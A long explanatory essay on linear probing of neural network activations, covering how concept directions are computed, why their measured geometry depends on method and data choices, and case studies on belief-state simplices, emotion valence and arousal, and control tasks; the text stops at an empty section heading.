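# Measuring concept directions with linear probes, and telling real geometry from artefacts of the probe and its data

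## How a linear probe turns examples into a concept direction

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers fit to the internal activity of a neural network to predict some property of the input, such as whether a statement is true, whether a review is favourable, or where on the globe a city lies. The network stays unchanged. Fitting the probe produces a vector, and researchers often take that vector to be the direction in which the network represents the property. They can then compare the vectors for different properties. Much recent work on language models reports geometry found in this way, including concepts at right angles, concepts in clusters, weekdays around a circle, and cities laid out as on a map.

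Researchers disagree about whether this geometry comes from the model, from the probe and its examples, or from the statistics of words in the training text. Much of the disagreement depends on small choices in how they compute the vectors.

### Activations and directions

A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer and token position it computes a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the smallest Llama-2 model. That list is the activation. Geometrically it is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Most probing takes place in the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the step at layer ℓ as

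h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where attention carries information between token positions and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at a single position. Since each layer only adds, the vector at layer 20 is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have written. No operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, as Barez and colleagues point out. A concept therefore has no special reason to occupy one coordinate, and researchers look for directions instead.

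The expectation that linear probes will find concept directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that an activation is roughly a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by a strength, so the dot product of the activation with a direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate three ideas that share the name: word pairs such as "king" and "queen" differ by a common vector, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, also distinguish a strong version, which covers all features, from a weak version, which covers only some. Weekdays, which some models arrange in a circle, are evidence against the strong version. Hardly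 any finding could refute the weak version, so Lee and colleagues want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the hypothesis should hold because attention and the output stage read the residual stream through linear maps, so a feature that reaches them this way has to occupy a fixed linear subspace. When they gave a small transformer a nonlinear output stage, it solved modular division with about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. Their argument is a good reason to try linear probes, but it doesn't determine the angles between concepts.

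### From sentences to a table of numbers

Training a linear probe starts with a set of labelled examples, called the probe set. For a yes-or-no concept, it contains examples with the concept and comparison examples without it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built theirs from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", filled in to make true or false statements, so that little besides truth would vary. The choice of labels matters as much as the choice of examples. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on records of the board game Othello, which represented discs linearly as "mine" or "yours" rather than as black or white. Linear probes for black against white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%.

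The researcher then chooses a layer and token position. Marks and Tegmark swapped activations between true and false prompts and found that information about a whole statement collects over its last word and the punctuation after it. They recorded activations at the full stop. When they used the last word instead, the main axes of variation sometimes grouped statements by that word, so that statements ending in "China" formed one cluster whether they were true or false. Other researchers average over all tokens or take the maximum.

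The researcher then runs each sentence through the network once and saves one vector for it. These vectors are the rows of an n × d matrix A, where n is the number of sentences and d is the number of coordinates in each vector.

In a toy example, a network's activations hold only two numbers, and each of eight restaurant reviews has a sentiment label and a number for how emphatic its wording is.

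| Review | Activation | Sentiment | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food was absolutely wonderful! | (4, 2) | positive | 2 |
| The food was fairly nice. | (0, −2) | positive | −2 |
| The staff were kind. | (3, −1) | positive | 0 |
| We enjoyed the soup. | (1, 1) | positive | 0 |
| The food was absolutely disgusting! | (0, 2) | negative | 2 |
| The food was fairly bland. | (−4, −2) | negative | −2 |
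| The staff were rude. | (−1, −1) | negative | 0 |
| We disliked the soup. | (−3, 1) | negative | 0 |

### Four recipes for the vector

The simplest recipe is the difference in means. With μ₁ for the mean activation of the positive examples and μ₀ for that of the comparison set,

w = μ₁ − μ₀

The positive reviews average (2, 0) and the negative ones average (−2, 0), so w = (4, 0). Only the direction matters, so we can rescale w to (1, 0). A review's score is the dot product of its activation with w, which here is just the first coordinate. The positive reviews score 4, 0, 3 and 1, and the negative ones score 0, −4, −1 and −3. The scores nearly separate the two groups, but "fairly nice" and "absolutely disgusting" both score 0, because emphatic wording also raises the first coordinate.

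Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for this. It takes account of how the examples scatter around their own class mean, which the within-class covariance matrix S records, and sets

w = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

The inverse shrinks the vector along directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot. In the reviews, S has 2.5 on the diagonal and 1.5 off it, and w is (2.5, −1.5), which has the same direction as (5, −3). The negative second entry subtracts the part of the score that emphasis contributes. Using (5, −3), the positive reviews score 7, 3, 9 and 1 and the negative ones score −3, −7, −1 and −9, which removes the tie.

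With real activations, S has thousands of rows and researchers estimate it from fewer examples than that, so it has no inverse. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) solve this by replacing S with S + λI, where I is the identity matrix. A small λ keeps the correction strong, and as λ grows, the vector's direction approaches that of the difference in means. They tested thirteen settings of λ, along with the plain difference in means, on truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. Prediction was best with λ near the average within-class variance, where a random example with the concept outscored a random one without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference in means.

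Logistic regression, probably the most common recipe, fits the vector by trial and improvement. It turns the score into a probability,

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·hᵢ + b)))

where hᵢ is the activation of example i and b is a constant, and then searches for the w and b that minimise the average of

−yᵢ log pᵢ − (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)

over the examples, with yᵢ equal to 1 for positive examples and 0 for the others. If the two classes overlap, the search ends at a definite vector. If some plane separates them perfectly, it never ends: doubling w makes every correct answer more confident, the loss falls again, and the weights grow without limit. Their direction still settles. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that under gradient descent it approaches, very slowly, the maximum-margin solution, meaning the w that solves

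minimise ‖w‖² subject to tᵢ(w·hᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i

with tᵢ equal to +1 or −1 according to the class. This w is perpendicular to the separating plane that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples. For the reviews it is (3, −1). Only the borderline cases fix it, "fairly nice" and "enjoyed the soup" on one side and their negative counterparts on the other; the remaining four reviews could move some way without affecting the answer.

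Perfect separation is the normal case. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) explains that a separating plane exists with high probability when dimensions far outnumber examples. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke fitted probes for 148 visual concepts in an image network, each on 50 positive and 50 negative pictures, and all 148 were perfectly separable. They also warn that the limiting direction depends on the fitting algorithm, and that Adam, a popular choice, leads to noticeably different solutions from plain gradient descent. Many researchers add a penalty on the size of w, which restores a definite solution but makes the direction depend on the penalty.

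In the reviews, the directions found by LDA and logistic regression both tilt away from the line between the class means. Marks and Tegmark describe the same tilt with hypothetical data, and consider it a weakness of logistic regression if the aim is to find the direction of truth itself. The tilt improves prediction, but the weight vector is no longer the direction in which activations move when the label changes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the weight vector a filter and the direction of movement a pattern.

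For numeric labels the standard recipe is ridge regression. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used it to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activation at the last token of their names. With the targets in a matrix Y,

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

which minimises the squared prediction error plus λ times the squared size of W. (Researchers first subtract the means from the activations and targets, or fit a constant; in the reviews the means are already zero.) With emphasis as the target and λ = 0, the eight reviews give the direction (1, 5). Raise λ to 24 and the direction becomes (1, 2); let it grow without limit and it approaches (1, 1). So the penalty turns the vector as well as shortening it, which is easy to forget when the only reason for choosing λ was a better prediction score. Ridge also accepts two-class labels. With sentiment coded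 as +1 and −1 and no penalty it returns (5, −3), the LDA direction.

### Reading geometry off the vectors

To compare two directions u and v, researchers compute the cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For a set of concepts they arrange the values in a table with one row and one column for each. Here is such a table for sentiment and emphasis, with each direction computed once from means and once by regression without a penalty. The means direction for emphasis is the average of the two most emphatic reviews minus the average of the two flattest, (4, 4).

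| | Sentiment, means | Sentiment, regression | Emphasis, means | Emphasis, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, means | 1 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Sentiment, regression | 0.86 | 1 | 0.24 | −0.34 |
| Emphasis, means | 0.71 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Emphasis, regression | 0.20 | −0.34 | 0.83 | 1 |

Applied to the same network and reviews, the two recipes give fairly similar directions for each concept, with cosines of 0.86 and 0.83. But they give very different angles between sentiment and emphasis, 45 degrees using the means and 110 degrees using regression.

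A cosine also depends on the coordinates. Doubling the second number in every activation increases the angle between the two means directions from 45 to 63 degrees. Park and colleagues show that stretching or shearing a language model's space of output-word vectors leaves every next-word probability unchanged if the context vectors are changed to compensate. Training therefore does not single out the ordinary dot product as the right one for measuring angles. Fitting software also often rescales each coordinate to unit variance before it fits a probe. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) undoes this rescaling before computing any cosine, by dividing each coefficient by the standard deviation of its coordinate.

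Processing the vectors before comparing them can also affect the cosines in the table. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fitted probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, then used the Gram–Schmidt procedure to subtract from each direction its overlap with the preceding ones. The largest absolute cosine afterwards was 0.069, which they took as confirmation that orthogonality is a property of the model. But Gram–Schmidt makes almost any set of vectors orthogonal, so only the cosines measured before it could support that conclusion.

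Some concepts need more than one direction. A probe for K classes, such as the seven weekdays, has a weight vector for each class. Adding the same vector to all of them doesn't change any prediction, so only the differences between them matter, and these span a subspace of at most K − 1 dimensions. When the directions come from class means instead, the equivalent step is to subtract the average of the class means from each one. A probe with two numeric targets has two weight vectors, which span a plane. Gurnee and Tegmark obtained their map by projecting place names onto the latitude and longitude vectors.

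When there are many directions, researchers often stack them as the rows of a matrix and compute its principal components, which are the perpendicular axes along which the rows vary most, ordered by how much variation each captures. The seven weekday vectors form a circle if the top two components account for most of the variation and the vectors fall around a ring in calendar order. A plot of the two components should report their share of the variation, because any set of vectors looks flat when drawn on two axes. The sign of a component is arbitrary. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) chooses it by a majority vote over labelled examples, whereas a difference in means already has a fixed sign. Without such a step, a cosine of −0.9 between two components could just as well have been +0.9.

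Researchers can also look for a concept direction by eye in plots of raw activations. Marks and Tegmark plotted a 13-billion-parameter model's activations for statements of the form "x is larger than y" together with those for "x is smaller than y". True statements separated from false ones in both sets, but in opposite directions.

### Scoring and choosing a layer

None of this is of much interest if the probe cannot predict its label, so researchers score it on examples that played no part in the fit. For two classes the usual score is the AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. The reviews offer 16 such pairs. The difference in means orders 15 of them correctly and ties on one, which counts as half, so its AUC is 15.5/16, or 0.97. A guess would get 0.5. For numeric targets the usual score is

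R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always naming the average. The unpenalised emphasis probe has an R² of 0.86. Both numbers flatter the probe, since they come from the very reviews that supplied the fit. On held-out place names from around the world, Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes reached 0.91 in the largest Llama-2 model.

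The choice of layer needs the same care, because if someone tries thirty layers on the test sentences and reports the best score, that score is partly luck. One remedy is to split the data three ways, fitting the probe on one part, choosing the settings on another and scoring on the rest. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) does this for the token position, choosing between last token, maximum and mean by validation accuracy and then scoring on 500 separate sentences. Gurnee and Tegmark tuned their ridge penalty by cross-validation within the training set. Sadeghi and Becker fixed the layer in advance at about 44% of each model's depth, and in a later sweep over ten depths, that layer's average AUC was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model.

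Even a clean held-out score needs a baseline. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B contradictory instructions from the developer and the user, and trained probes to predict which it would follow. Their best probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.97. However, a classifier given only which instructions were in conflict, their style and their arrangement already reached 0.80. Only the 17-point difference can be credited to the activations, rather than the full gain over chance (0.5). A control task, in which the probe has to fit random labels, provides a different kind of baseline.

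### Where accuracy and direction part

If a probe passes all of these checks, a linear function of the activations predicts the label, but many other linear functions may predict it equally well. Any direction between 0 and 45 degrees below the horizontal axis separates the eight reviews perfectly. The LDA and maximum-margin directions both fall in this range, 12.5 degrees apart, and both have an AUC of 1.

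With more dimensions, a probe's direction can vary in more ways without changing its training scores. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) trained probes on 400 examples in spaces of 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions. Each space has a subspace of at least 1,648 dimensions in which the training examples have no component, and adding any vector from that subspace to the probe would leave every training score unchanged. Logistic regression reached a held-out AUC of exactly 1.0 in 67% of the paper's comparisons, against 17% for the difference in means, and AUC cannot rank directions that all score 1.0.

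In work by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, probes that predicted well still pointed in very different directions. On the same activations, balanced accuracy peaked at 0.81 for the difference in means, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for LDA, each at a different layer. Logistic regression and LDA both predicted well, yet the absolute cosine between their directions averaged only 0.296 across layers. The difference in means had even lower average absolute cosines, 0.022 with LDA and 0.069 with logistic regression, but this could be because it was a poor probe here, hardly better than the 0.80 baseline.

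A probe can also be accurate because it detects things that usually appear with the concept. For each of their visual concepts, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected pictures without the concept that an ordinary probe had wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe with those pictures as its positive examples. The training pictures for the second "horse" probe thus contained no horses. On average, these second probes still classified the real concept with 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary ones, and the mean cosine between the two kinds of probe was 0.62. Much of what the ordinary probes detected was evidently the concept's usual surroundings.

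A more modest test is to compute the direction twice, from different halves of the data, and compare the results. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* did this by splitting its texts by topic. For English text in one model, the agreement between halves was 0.858 for differences in means and 0.516 for logistic regression weights, at a layer and penalty not tuned for stability. Logistic regression thus gave the less repeatable direction, even though it tends to predict better as measured by AUC. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the general point for image models that classes can be linearly separable without a consistent direction for the concept.

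Held-out accuracy tests whether a linear function can predict a label. Claims that two concepts are orthogonal, or that seven of them form a ring, depend on where the vectors point, which accuracy can leave uncertain. For example, a probe can sort eight restaurant reviews perfectly while its direction remains uncertain by 45 degrees.

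## The view that probes recover structure the model already has

Some researchers think the geometry found by probes belongs to the model. In their view, a network that learns to predict text also learns to represent the hidden structure behind it. That structure has a definite geometry, and a linear probe finds a projection that makes it visible. These researchers have better evidence than the probes' accuracy. In the best cases, they predicted the geometry before looking for it, and it disappeared under controls that should destroy it. The two main cases are artificial sequences, whose hidden structure is known exactly, and emotions.

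### Beliefs in a triangle

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on the output of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each move. Theirs has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. A state usually persists from one step to the next, and each token mostly goes with one of the states. The transformer receives only the tokens. To predict the next one as well as possible, an observer has to work out from the tokens so far how probable each hidden state is. These three probabilities are the observer's belief state. If η is the current belief, written as a row, and T(x) is the matrix of probabilities of emitting token x while moving from one state to another, the belief after seeing x is

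η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

where the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. An observer who has seen nothing starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). In this process an A changes the belief to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and a B after that changes it to (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Such a shape, with any number of corners, is called a simplex. Every sequence of tokens leads to a point in the triangle. Together, the points form a fractal because each new token applies one of the same three maps to the whole pattern again. Shai and colleagues could compute this fractal from the Markov model without examining the transformer.

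They then recorded the transformer's final-layer activations, which have 64 dimensions, and used ordinary least squares to fit

b ≈ Wa + c

where a is an activation and b the optimal observer's belief after the same tokens. When they plotted the fitted beliefs, the fractal appeared, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

### Does the regression draw the picture?

The obvious objection is that the regression used the fractal itself as its targets. With enough adjustable parameters, a regression can reproduce any targets, whatever the activations contain, and the plot would then show only the labels. The same objection applies to Gurnee and Tegmark's world map.

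Shai and colleagues replied by shuffling the targets, so that each activation was paired with the belief for some other input, and fitting the regression again. The shuffled targets still formed exactly the same fractal, but the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. When activations carry no information about their targets, the best least-squares prediction is the average target, which here is the centre.

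The collapse also depends on having far more inputs than dimensions. Three tokens and ten positions allow 88,572 sequences, while the regression has only 65 adjustable numbers for each coordinate. With 400 examples in 2,048 dimensions, it could have fit the shuffled fractal as closely as the real one, and only held-out examples would have revealed the difference. Shai and colleagues also ran this check, fitting the regression on 20% of the inputs and recovering the fractal on the other 80%.

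The shuffle shows that the activations carry information about the beliefs, but not that training put it there, since even an untrained network's activations depend on its input tokens. So Shai and colleagues repeated the regression at several points during training, and found that the fractal emerged gradually. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, tracked this more closely in 16 transformers, each trained for 10 million steps. The probe's error and the prediction error fell together, both roughly as power laws. In a single run of 100 million steps, however, the probe's error began to rise at about 50 million and then seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer cannot represent the ideal beliefs exactly and learns a close approximation instead. The fractal predicted from theory would then be very close to the model's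 own geometry, but not an exact match.

This first process is a rather easy test because its next-token probabilities already determine the belief, so a model that predicts the next token well must carry nearly the same triangle at its last layer. Shai and colleagues therefore tried a second process, which emits two random bits, then a bit that depends on whether they differ, and then starts again. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The transformer had kept distinctions that would matter only for later tokens. It did not have to encode them linearly to do the task. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves it perfectly without a linear encoding of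 the beliefs.

This second result has a weakness that the first does not. Shai and colleagues could not find the 36 beliefs in any one layer, only in the joined activations of all layers, which have at least 256 dimensions. If the activations form 36 separate clusters in a space that large, a linear map can usually move the clusters into any arrangement. Shuffling individual inputs would break up the clusters, so it cannot detect this problem. A stricter control would keep each cluster together and shuffle which belief is assigned to it.

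### From toy processes to language

A transformer with 64 dimensions and three tokens is much simpler than a language model. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave sequences from hidden Markov models to Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary pretrained model, without training it on them. A linear probe recovered the triangle of beliefs for a three-state process, with visible noise. To constrain the probe, they limited its input to the leading principal components of the activations. With nine components, R² was high in the early and late layers, and with 243 the recovery was nearly perfect from layer 1 onward. They also describe a shuffle test like the one above, in which the probe is trained on shuffled beliefs and tested on unshuffled ones. However, recovering a belief does not show that the model uses it. In one type of process, replacing the entire activation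 at an early layer did not change the output, even though the probe recovered the belief well there.

The researchers in this experiment still chose the process. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) looked for simplices in Gemma-2-9B as it read ordinary web text, with no known beliefs to use as targets. The search started from a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of 16,384. Levinson grouped directions that lie in a common subspace, fitted a simplex to each group's activity, and kept 13 candidates.

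Fitting a simplex to a cloud of points tends to produce a simplex, so the fit is weak evidence by itself. Several unrelated features, each active in its own contexts, could cover a triangle without the model representing a mixture of its corners. In that case, the best single feature should predict the next token as well as the position in the triangle does. For 5 of the 13 candidates, the position predicted better, at least for some of the text. None of three random groupings passed this test, but if random groupings passed at the same rate of 5 in 13, all three would fail about 23% of the time. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

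*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) describes a test that combines natural-looking prose with a known answer. Jerpelea had a language model, Gemma-2-2B, write 400,000 short documents, and at every token pushed its activations along one of eight directions chosen to be unrelated to one another. The active direction stayed the same for the next token with probability 0.95, and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring of eight. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on only the text. The optimal observer knows the ring and exactly how each direction changes Gemma's word probabilities.

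The probe recovered the observer's beliefs from the new model's activations with an R² of 0.49 on 1,000 held-out documents. The state to which the probe assigned the highest probability was the true one for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 76.2% for the optimal observer and about 12.5% for guessing among eight states.

Jerpelea trained two further models as controls:

- The first learned from text written without any pushing. Its R² was low, though the probe still identified the state more often than chance, since the eight directions are ordinary features of language.
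- The second learned from text with the same eight directions, but each switch could lead to any of the other seven. It reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52%.

Most of the 0.49 therefore comes from recognising the active direction in the recent words, and knowledge of the ring adds about 0.08. In support of this reading, the main model and the second control did equally well on the text before each document's first switch, where knowing the ring is useless.

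Jerpelea also asked whether the eight states themselves lie on a ring, which is a separate question from whether the model tracks beliefs about them. The mean activations for the eight states did form a ring in the first two principal components, in the right order. But Jerpelea saw that this could be an artefact. Just after a switch, the activations may still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and this pulls each mean towards its neighbours. With only the opening stretches included, the ring vanished from the first two components. Jerpelea then searched all planes for one, by fitting

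μᵢ ≈ u cos(2πi/8) + v sin(2πi/8)

where μᵢ is the mean activation for state i and the vectors u and v span the plane. The best fit accounted for 38% of the variance among the means. Eight states can go round a ring in 2,520 different orders, and the true order gave the best fit of them all. In both controls it came somewhere in the middle.

This shuffle is the stricter kind because it rearranges whole states rather than single examples, and the true order is unlikely to have ranked first out of 2,520 by luck. But the ring is faint, because this kind of fit explains an average of two-sevenths of the variance (29%) across all the orders, whatever the data, and the true order explained about nine percentage points more. The result also covers only one ring in one model, and Jerpelea did not test whether the ring affects the model's output.

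### Emotions arranged by valence and arousal

The prediction for emotions came from psychology. Psychologists often describe an emotion by its valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and its arousal, from calm to excited. James Russell's 1980 circumplex model arranges emotions in a circle on these two axes.

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found a similar arrangement in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, describes their method and repeats it on another model. Sofroniew and colleagues used 205,200 short stories, each depicting one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories, from the 50th token onward, and subtracted the average over all 171 emotions. To remove confounds, they took out the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral dialogues.

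The first principal component of the resulting 171 vectors explained about 27% of the variance and the second about 14%. For the 45 emotions with human ratings from the 1970s, the first component correlated with rated pleasure at 0.81 and the second with rated arousal at 0.66. The ratings were not used to compute the vectors or the components, so the objection about regression targets does not apply here.

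Hollowell kept every choice that Sofroniew and colleagues had disclosed and changed the model to Gemma 2 27B, from a different company and without any training as an assistant. The original stories were unavailable, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote new ones. The first two components now held 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance and correlated with pleasure and arousal at 0.72 and 0.67. Hollowell shuffled the emotion labels 5,000 times, and no shuffle matched either correlation. The arrangement was almost identical from layer 27 to layer 34. (Much of the valence structure is already present in Gemma's static word embeddings, which matters for the view that word statistics supply the geometry.)

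Hollowell counts valence as replicated but not arousal, even though arousal's correlation was marginally higher than in Claude. Valence held up across layers and across smaller sets of emotions. Arousal consistently matched the second component only in the later layers, and only with the full list of emotions. In random subsets of 27 emotions, its median correlation fell to 0.43. This is probably because the second and third components explain similar shares of the variance (13.4% and 11.6%), so a small change in the data can rotate them into each other. Together, the two components tracked arousal better (0.75) than the second did alone. The activations therefore seem to carry information about arousal, but it is too strong to say that the second component is arousal.

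The researchers' choice of words also explains why 93 of the 171 emotions fall on the negative side of Gemma's valence axis. The list has more words for unpleasant emotions than for pleasant ones, so the imbalance isn't evidence that the model leans towards negative feeling. Hollowell compared each emotion's position with the position predicted from independent human ratings, which were available for 161 of the emotions. Based on valence ratings alone, 101 of those would fall on the negative side, but only 88 do on Gemma's axis. Zero on the axis is the average of the listed emotions, so a different list would move it.

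### Finding the axes or fitting them

Principal component analysis doesn't use valence or arousal ratings. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead fitted the axes to ratings. They computed vectors for 27 emotions from labelled texts, subtracting the mean activation of neutral texts. They then asked the model to rate each emotion word for valence and arousal, and used ridge regression to find the combinations of principal components that best matched its ratings.

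| Emotion vectors | Axes | Valence | Arousal | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 171 emotions | First two components | 0.81 | 0.66 | Human |
| Gemma 2 27B, 171 emotions | First two components | 0.72 | 0.67 | Human |
| Llama 3.1-8B, 27 emotions | Best single component | 0.89 | 0.54 | Model's own |
| Llama 3.1-8B, 27 emotions | Fitted to the ratings | 0.97 | 0.87 | Model's own |

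The correlations in the last row are high partly because the axes were chosen to make them high. With 27 emotions, an unpenalised regression on ten components would correlate with completely random ratings at about 0.6. Sun and colleagues provide a harder test, in which they projected 44,728 single words onto the fitted axes and compared the results with human ratings. Valence correlated at 0.71 and arousal at only 0.23. They attribute the low figure to the lack of context, since how exciting a word is depends on its situation, and this is plausible. Still, the 0.87 should not be read as a measure of how well the axis generalises. (They also steered the models along both axes and changed the tone of their output, which is evidence of another kind.)

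On the fitted axes the 27 emotions form a rough circle. Sun and colleagues point out that their method does not strictly guarantee this, because the ratings concern emotion words while the vectors come from passages of text. But the closer the fit, the more the plot must resemble a plot of the ratings themselves, so the objection about regression targets applies here. The circle is also less clear in some models than in others. Sun and colleagues measure roundness by dividing the average distance from the fitted centre by the standard deviation of those distances. Llama scores 4.1 and two Qwen models score 3.1 and 2.8. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would score 2.8, so only Llama's emotions clearly form a ring.

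If an unsupervised component matches human valence ratings, then valence is one of the largest differences among the emotion vectors, and the analysis found it without using the ratings. A fitted axis can find a property that is too small, or too mixed with others, to get its own component, but it doesn't show much about how prominent that property is. This difference between the methods explains most of the apparent disagreement over arousal. When Hollowell fitted an arousal axis to Gemma's vectors, the correlation rose to 0.89, close to the 0.87 in Llama, and the random subsets of 27 Gemma emotions showed the same weak single component that Sun and colleagues had found.

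The arrangement also appears when the distances between emotions are measured without emotion vectors. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier for every pair of emotions to tell the two apart from the activations, and used its test accuracy as the distance between them. They turned these distances into a flat map with multidimensional scaling, which places points so that their distances match a given table. They rotated and resized each map to fit human valence and arousal ratings as closely as possible, then did the same with the emotion labels shuffled 2,000 times. The real labels fitted significantly better in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and in 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B. At the 5% threshold, chance would produce about two such layers in each model. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so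 the counts overstate the evidence somewhat, but the fit was significant in all of the last 14 layers of Mistral.

The strongest part of the case from emotions is that different models and methods agree, especially on valence. The Claude and Gemma results are not fully independent, however, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories for both studies. The choice of stories can greatly affect the results. Hollowell cites van der Ben and colleagues (2026), whose best correlation with arousal was 0.17 to 0.21 on one collection of stories and 0.41 to 0.45 on another.

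## The view that the probe and its examples supply the structure

On the sceptical view, a high score or a tidy cluster may depend little on how the network represents the concept, because the probe is a trained model and a researcher chose its examples. The probe may have learned the task by itself, using the activations only to identify the word. Or it may detect a confound, such as the layout of the prompt, that varies with the concept in its examples. These two faults need different checks, and a probe can pass one check while failing the other badly.

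### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised the standard check for a probe that learns the task by itself. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe gives every word one of 45 tags, such as plural noun or past-tense verb. Many words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe that can recognise the word can score well by memorising each word's usual tag, even if the activations contain nothing else about grammar. Testing on new sentences doesn't reveal this, because most of their words also appeared in the training data.

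Hewitt and Liang therefore built a second task that only memory can solve. For each word in the vocabulary they drew one of the 45 tags at random and kept it fixed wherever the word occurs, so that "run" might get tag 17 in every sentence. They trained a probe of the same design on these random tags and defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The control task gives each word one fixed random tag, much as the belief experiments shuffle whole states rather than single inputs. If it had drawn a new tag for every occurrence of a word, no probe could have beaten guessing on the test sentences, and the control could not have measured how well a probe memorizes.

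They fitted the probes to the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two recurrent layers.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe did better because random tags scatter the words that share a tag across activation space. A linear probe has one weight vector per tag, about 46,000 weights in all, so a single direction has to pick out each scattered set. The probe with a hidden layer has more than a million weights, and it can build 1,000 detectors for small groups of words and then add them up. This extra power gained a tenth of a point on the real tags.

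Linearity alone doesn't prevent memorising, because the linear probe still reproduced 71.2% of the random tags. Restricting both kinds of probe to ten dimensions reduced memorising with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a popular remedy that randomly switches off parts of the input during training, did not help the multilayer probes on this task.

Memorisation can inflate a probe's score only when the same items appear in training and testing. Gurnee and Tegmark tested their map on place names that the probe had never seen, so memorised coordinates could not help. Selectivity also doesn't reveal confounds. A probe that detects the layout of a prompt would have high selectivity, because the layout is present in the activations and the probe would do badly on random labels.

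Researchers who think the structure belongs to the model also use control tasks. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, asked how few dimensions a probe needs to come within five points of its best accuracy on ELMo and on BERT, an early transformer. It needed 4 to 10 dimensions for parts of speech and 26 to 256 for random tags. The same procedure didn't produce the small number for random tags, so that number is a property of the real tags in these activations. When the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, however, the control task needed about as few dimensions as the real one, probably because the control had only three possible random behaviours and was too easy.

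### Untrained networks

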